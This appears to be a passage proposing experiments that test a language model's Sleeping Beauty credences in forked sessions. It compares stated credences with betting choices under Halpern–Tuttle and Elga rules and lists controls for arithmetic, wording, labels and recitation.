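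Conitzer showed that different answers to Sleeping Beauty can lead to different choices, so an experimenter could test a model with a forked session. The saved transcript could describe a random draw that gives Heads with probability 0.6 and Tails with probability 0.4. The experimenter would run one branch after Heads and four after Tails, with no communication between branches. With these numbers, a model that recites 1/2 or 1/3 would be wrong under both the Halpern–Tuttle and Elga rules.

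The experimenter then runs the plan many times. In half of the runs, he asks every branch for its credence in Tails. In the other half, he offers every branch a ticket that pays $1 after Tails and tells it to maximize the total winnings of all branches. He varies the price between runs and records whether the model buys, because asking it to name a price would only produce another report. He keeps the question and the offer in separate runs so that stating a credence can't influence the purchase.

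| Rule and decision theory | Credence in Tails | Buys at prices up to |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Tuttle rule, causal | 0.40 | $0.40 |
| Halpern–Tuttle rule, evidential | 0.40 | $0.73 |
| Elga rule, causal | 0.73 | $0.73 |
| Elga rule, evidential | 0.73 | $0.91 |

A model that will pay at most 73 cents fits two of the combinations in the table, and the credence it states shows which one. The same limit also fits an agent that chooses the best policy without any self-locating credence. A model that states a credence of 0.40 but buys at 90 cents fits none of the combinations.

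The experiment would also need some controls:

- **Arithmetic.** The experimenter asks what share of all branches would follow Heads over 1,000 runs. The expected answer is 600/2,200, or about 27%, whichever credence rule the model follows. A wrong answer suggests a problem with counting.
- **Wording.** He rewrites the story, swaps the names of the outcomes and changes the order of the options. A model with a settled rule should give the same credence and buy at the same prices each time.
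- **Labels.** He tells some branches that they are branch 1. If a model applies either rule again to its new information set, its credence in Tails should be 0.40. If it instead conditionalizes on the label, starting from the Halpern–Tuttle credences with an equal split, it should be 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14.
- **Recitation.** In a separate session, he asks the model to explain the Sleeping Beauty problem and say which answer it favours. He can then check whether a model that endorses 1/3 in the abstract also follows the Elga rule when it is one of the branches.

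The same approach would work for imperfect recall. The experimenter could restore a session after its first choice, as in the absent-minded driver problem, and count how often the model continues. With the problem's original payoffs, the best plan is to continue two-thirds of the time. The experimenter could compare the model's actual rate with the plan it recommends before it starts and with its reported credence, when it reaches a junction, that it is at the first one.
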